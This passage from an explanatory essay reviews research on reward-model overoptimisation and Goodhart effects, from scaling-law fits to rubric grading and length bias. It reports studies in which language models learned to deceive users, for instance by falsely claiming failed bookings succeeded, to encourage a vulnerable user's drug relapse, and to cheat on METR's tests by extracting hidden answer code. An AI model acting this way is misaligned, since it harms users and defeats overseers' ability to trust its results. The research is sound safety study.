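An agent with a constant bias and an agent with an incomplete proxy should produce different curves as they optimise harder. Suppose the dosing assistant that aims five milligrams too high starts at zero and gradually raises the dose for a patient who needs 40 milligrams. The doctor's loss, the squared error, falls from 1,600 to 0 at 40 milligrams and then rises to 25 at 45, where the assistant stops. A constant bias can therefore make the result slightly worse late in optimisation, but here the rise undoes less than 2 percent of the earlier improvement. If the assistant instead starts with random errors around its target and becomes more precise, the doctor's average loss only falls, and it levels off at 25.

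When a proxy leaves out an attribute and the omission is harmful, the principal's utility can rise, peak and then keep falling as long as the omitted attribute can still fall. Utility followed this pattern with the agent that maximised happiness and ignored beauty when it started with two units of each.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation increases. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that the true reward can improve steadily or decline from the start when the proxy is imperfect. He adds that a score that is always too high by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks all answers correctly. By contrast, a constant bias in the delegation model shifts the agent's preferred action.

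### A stand-in for human judges

To train a chatbot, developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then optimise the chatbot against the reward model. To see when further optimisation stops helping, they would need new human judgments at every stage, which is expensive.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these choices to serve as proxies. They then optimised language models against each proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

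They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. For both, they measured how far the new distribution of answers had moved from the original one by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and took its square root, d, as the distance. The gold score first rose and then fell, and these formulas fitted it well:

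- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β how strongly the curve bends down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The other curve returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times its peak distance.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000. They note that the formulas imply an unlimited loss if optimisation continues forever, and compare this with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. But 60,000 samples correspond to a KL divergence of only about 10, so the unlimited loss is an extrapolation.

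Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more comparisons also reduced overoptimisation. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimise more than one with 1.2 billion, unlike many of the larger networks in the tests by Pan and colleagues.

These results fit a proxy that learned imperfectly from its data at least as well as one with a missing attribute. The gold model's choices reflected everything that affected its scores, so a proxy with more data or more capacity could recover more of it. By contrast, if the clinic's managers never mention diagnoses, the scheduling assistant can't learn about them from a longer record of waiting times. Gao and colleagues say that their experiment leaves out a second source of overoptimisation, the gap between the labels and what people want. An attribute that the raters neglect would be part of that gap.

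### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to unusual situations where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on the proxy in a way that breaks its link with the goal, like a teacher who changes the marks instead of teaching. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led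 people to breed cobras.

Omission can produce several of the four kinds of Goodhart effect, and is not a fifth kind itself. Manheim and Garrabrant consider a goal with several causes, of which the metric tracks only some. The result is regressional if the ignored cause varies like ordinary noise, and extremal if it varies in some other way. They also describe an agent that finds a cause that used to be constant and changes it to raise the metric, which they class as an adversarial effect. The scheduling assistant does this when it shortens consultations that have always lasted fifteen minutes. We therefore can't tell from the kind of Goodhart effect alone whether the proxy omitted anything.

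Ordinary noise is the easiest rival explanation to test. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus noise that averages zero, and the true score and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. Answers with proxy scores 4 points above the mean then have true scores that average 2 points above the mean. The average true score rises half as fast as the proxy score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that such noise can't explain their curves, and they attribute the fall in true score mainly to extremal effects.

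Noise can do more damage when extreme values are more frequent. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough compared with very good outcomes, a higher proxy score goes with a lower true score among the top candidates. Optimizing for a reward model that occasionally gives nonsense an enormous score could therefore lower the true score, even if the reward model omits nothing that the true score measures.

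Errors in ranking the best answers could also make a proxy look acceptable under light optimisation and then fail. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares a proxy that reverses the order of the best answers with one that reverses the order of the worst. The first fails in this way, while the second does little harm. If the proxy reverses the order of the top 30 percent, the answer it scores highest is at the 70th percentile of true quality, and an unlimited search would end there. If the proxy instead omits an attribute with no lower bound, there is no such limit on how far true quality can fall.

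Errors caused by unfamiliar inputs are harder to distinguish from errors caused by omission. Gao and colleagues imagine a proxy trained on answers where the longer ones are always better. It learns to reward length and continues to do so where more words no longer help. It would be correct to say either that the proxy is scoring unfamiliar answers or that it omits concision.

A trained system may also learn a goal that matches its reward in training but differs from it elsewhere. This probably doesn't explain Gao and colleagues' curves, because the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell. If the system had learned some other goal, there would be no particular reason for the proxy score to keep rising.

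### When the proxy runs out of data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated Gao and colleagues' design with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and had the gold model compare up to 300,000 pairs.

Their main result concerns how far it is worth optimising with a given amount of data. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence allowed, the gain in true reward is at most about

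σ√(2 min{K, log(pM)}),

where σ is the spread in the quality of answers and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(pM), additional optimisation can't raise this limit and risks overoptimisation. With p close to 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the useful K but raises the possible gain by only about 41 percent. Formulas of this form explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in their experiments.

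The comparisons in this model cover everything that matters, so a shortage of data is enough to stop the improvement. A curve that rises and levels off therefore does not prove that the raters have a constant bias. The designer could check by collecting more comparisons of the same kind. The shortfall should shrink if it came from a shortage of data and remain if it came from a constant bias.

Other work finds overoptimisation under newer methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted those results, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before they score do better than others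 on validation tests, but often do worse than others when developers train a system against them.

Retraining the proxy on fresh judgments has limited benefit. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, k rounds of retraining should raise the final score by βd log k. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy that learned only from an expert model's numerical scores regained its agreement with the expert after each update, but the trained model overoptimised it within 200 steps every time. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments was considerably harder to overoptimise, which suggests that the scores alone left out useful information.

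A small study of legal reasoning found a steeper decline. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that between the 15th and 45th training steps, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. By the end of training, on a set of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. These figures are consistent with either a reward that omitted accuracy or one that measured it badly.

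### A better grader and the same checklist

A researcher can tell a missing attribute from a badly measured one by improving the measurement and seeing whether the problem goes away. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric, a checklist of the points a good answer should contain, and a grader model marked which of them the answer satisfied.

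One experiment compared training with a weak grader to training with a strong one. A credit counted as wrong if three leading models from different companies all rejected it. With the weak grader, the share of newly earned credits that were wrong rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

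The problem appears to go beyond measurement errors that a better grader could fix. Mahmoud and colleagues used the three reference models to compare the medical model trained with the strong grader with the original model. The reference models chose the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when they had the checklist, but chose the original on 78.4 percent when they didn't.

| Quality (scale of 1 to 7) | Change after training |
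|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The checklists put about 90 percent of their weight on things an answer should contain, and less than 9 percent on errors or other things it should avoid. A person can easily list ten facts that belong in an answer about asthma, but can't list every false or irrelevant sentence that might appear there. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more wrong ones.

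This is the clearest evidence here for an omission as distinct from grader error, because the stronger grader roughly halved the fall in overall quality but did not remove it. The omission was only partial, since the checklists gave correctness a little weight. The evidence is also limited because Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once, used other models as judges, and did not test whether adding penalties for errors would have prevented the decline. The good HealthBench result offers little reassurance about the omitted qualities, because that test also uses checklists that mostly reward what an answer includes.

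The paper also shows that an automatic warning built from the checklist can't detect problems the checklist leaves out. It introduces a signal for when to stop training, which compares how the model answers on its own with how it answers when it can see the checklist. The signal worked well with the weak grader, peaking close to where the reference judges' checklist scores peaked. But with the strong grader it kept improving to the end, although judges without the checklist preferred the original model.

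A complete checklist can also fail if its criteria are misweighted. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the usual method adds up the points for all criteria, so an answer can miss a critical criterion and make up the loss with several easy ones. If a warning about a dangerous drug interaction is worth 3 points and four remarks about diet are worth 1 point each, an answer with only the remarks scores higher than one with only the warning.

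### What a thumbs-up leaves out

Companies can also train chatbots on the approval of their users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users who rated replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training. The tests covered four uses: political questions, help with bookings, talk about personal problems and advice on risky actions. The conversations started from about 128,000 different prompts.

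The feedback left out the users' longer-term welfare. A simulated user who wanted to go back to drugs liked a reply that encouraged him, and the score didn't count the later harm. In the booking task, the feedback also left out whether the reply was true. The booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see this, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. Such behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

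In one version, only 2 percent of the users in the conversations about personal problems rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and encouraged them, but still gave the others appropriate advice. A constant bias would have been visible in the first conversation, whereas someone who checked the conversations of 20 random users would have a 67 percent chance of finding none of the vulnerable ones.

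Williams and colleagues then tried to restore part of what the feedback lacked by having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped. But in the booking task, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. One would expect this if a designer protects one omitted attribute and leaves another exposed. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

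Noise is a poor explanation for these results, because the model identified the particular users who would approve of responses that were bad for them. Goal misgeneralisation is also unlikely, since the behaviour earned a high reward in the same kind of conversation the model had trained on. But Williams and colleagues wrote the prompts that made the simulated users easy to exploit, so the experiment shows what training on such feedback does, but not how often real users give it.

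A designer can also leave something out of the reward deliberately. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests language models in small text-based worlds where they see one reward, while a hidden score records safety. Leading models often earned a high visible reward but failed on the hidden score. They hadn't been trained on these tasks, so optimisation against this particular reward can't have caused the failures. Further training didn't help smaller models, which the paper attributes to their settling on a rewarding strategy before trying the safe one. In one task, a model behaved safely only because it had misunderstood the situation. This design ensures that the visible reward omits safety, but the hidden score alone doesn't explain why a model fails.

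### A score that depends on what counts as success

In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that found a large gap between scoring well and doing the tasks as intended. METR was measuring the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

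| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes as nearly seven weeks of full-time work, is about 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. METR's tasks can't measure such long horizons reliably, and discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

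An automatic test that checks only the final output omits an attribute its designers care about, namely whether the model solved the task by permitted means. The gap between the estimates suggests how much that attribute can matter. METR tested one finished model and did not vary the amount of optimisation, so the gap is not an overoptimisation curve. The source of the habit is also unclear from these figures. Training may have rewarded similar shortcuts, or the model may have carried over a more general habit from other tasks. METR adds that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

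Subtracting a constant wouldn't correct such a score, because the score is right on tasks without an exploitable fault and can count a failure as a success on tasks with one. METR had to look at the individual attempts and decide which ones counted.

### The preference for long answers

Some errors of AI systems look like a steady offset. For example, models that judge other models' answers often prefer longer answers, which a designer could in principle correct for with a single number.

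The rule for omitted attributes also determines when such a preference amounts to a constant bias. Suppose readers lose (L − L*)²/20,000 points when an answer has L words instead of the ideal L*, and the judge adds 0.01 points for every word. The highest-scoring answer is then 100 words too long on every question, and readers lose half a point. A designer who subtracts 0.01 points per word removes the error. But on questions where readers mind extra words only a tenth as much, the same preference makes the answer 1,000 words too long, and they lose 5 points. The bias in length is therefore constant only if readers' tolerance for long answers is the same on every question, although subtracting 0.01 points per word corrects the score in either case.

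*AudioJudge* (2025) offers evidence of a fairly harmless offset. When people had rated two spoken answers as equal, all the models it tested as judges preferred longer answers. The judges' rankings of the competing systems still had a correlation above 0.9 with the reference ranking. Pairs rated equal made up about a fifth of the data, and the preference for length did not favour any one system.

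The offset differs between judges, however. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five of them on a scale where zero means no preference for an expanded answer. Three scored between +0.24 and +0.44, while GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude scored −0.12. When the longer answer was complete and the shorter one had been cut off, all five usually chose the longer one, as they should. Subtracting the same amount from every judge's preference for length would therefore make some of them worse.

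*One Bias After Another* (2026) found a length-related bias in every reward model it tested. An older model preferred long answers. The developers of several newer models had chosen training data to remove that preference, and those models could prefer a short wrong answer to a correct one. The paper's correction reduced both errors in a controlled test without lowering accuracy, so the bias can be corrected, at least when the reward model chooses between existing answers.

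Training against a corrected score is a harder test, because the system can learn to exploit whatever error remains. The 2024 study of direct alignment algorithms added a correction for length to the training objective. This changed how much quality the model gained at a given KL divergence, but it didn't reduce the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. That would be expected if length was only one of several errors in the objective.

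The closest match to Holmström's agent among trained systems may still be the language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues used as advisers, but the experimenters gave those models their bias as a number. When a model picks up a preference for length from its raters, the designer has to estimate the size of that preference separately for each judge and again after each round of training.
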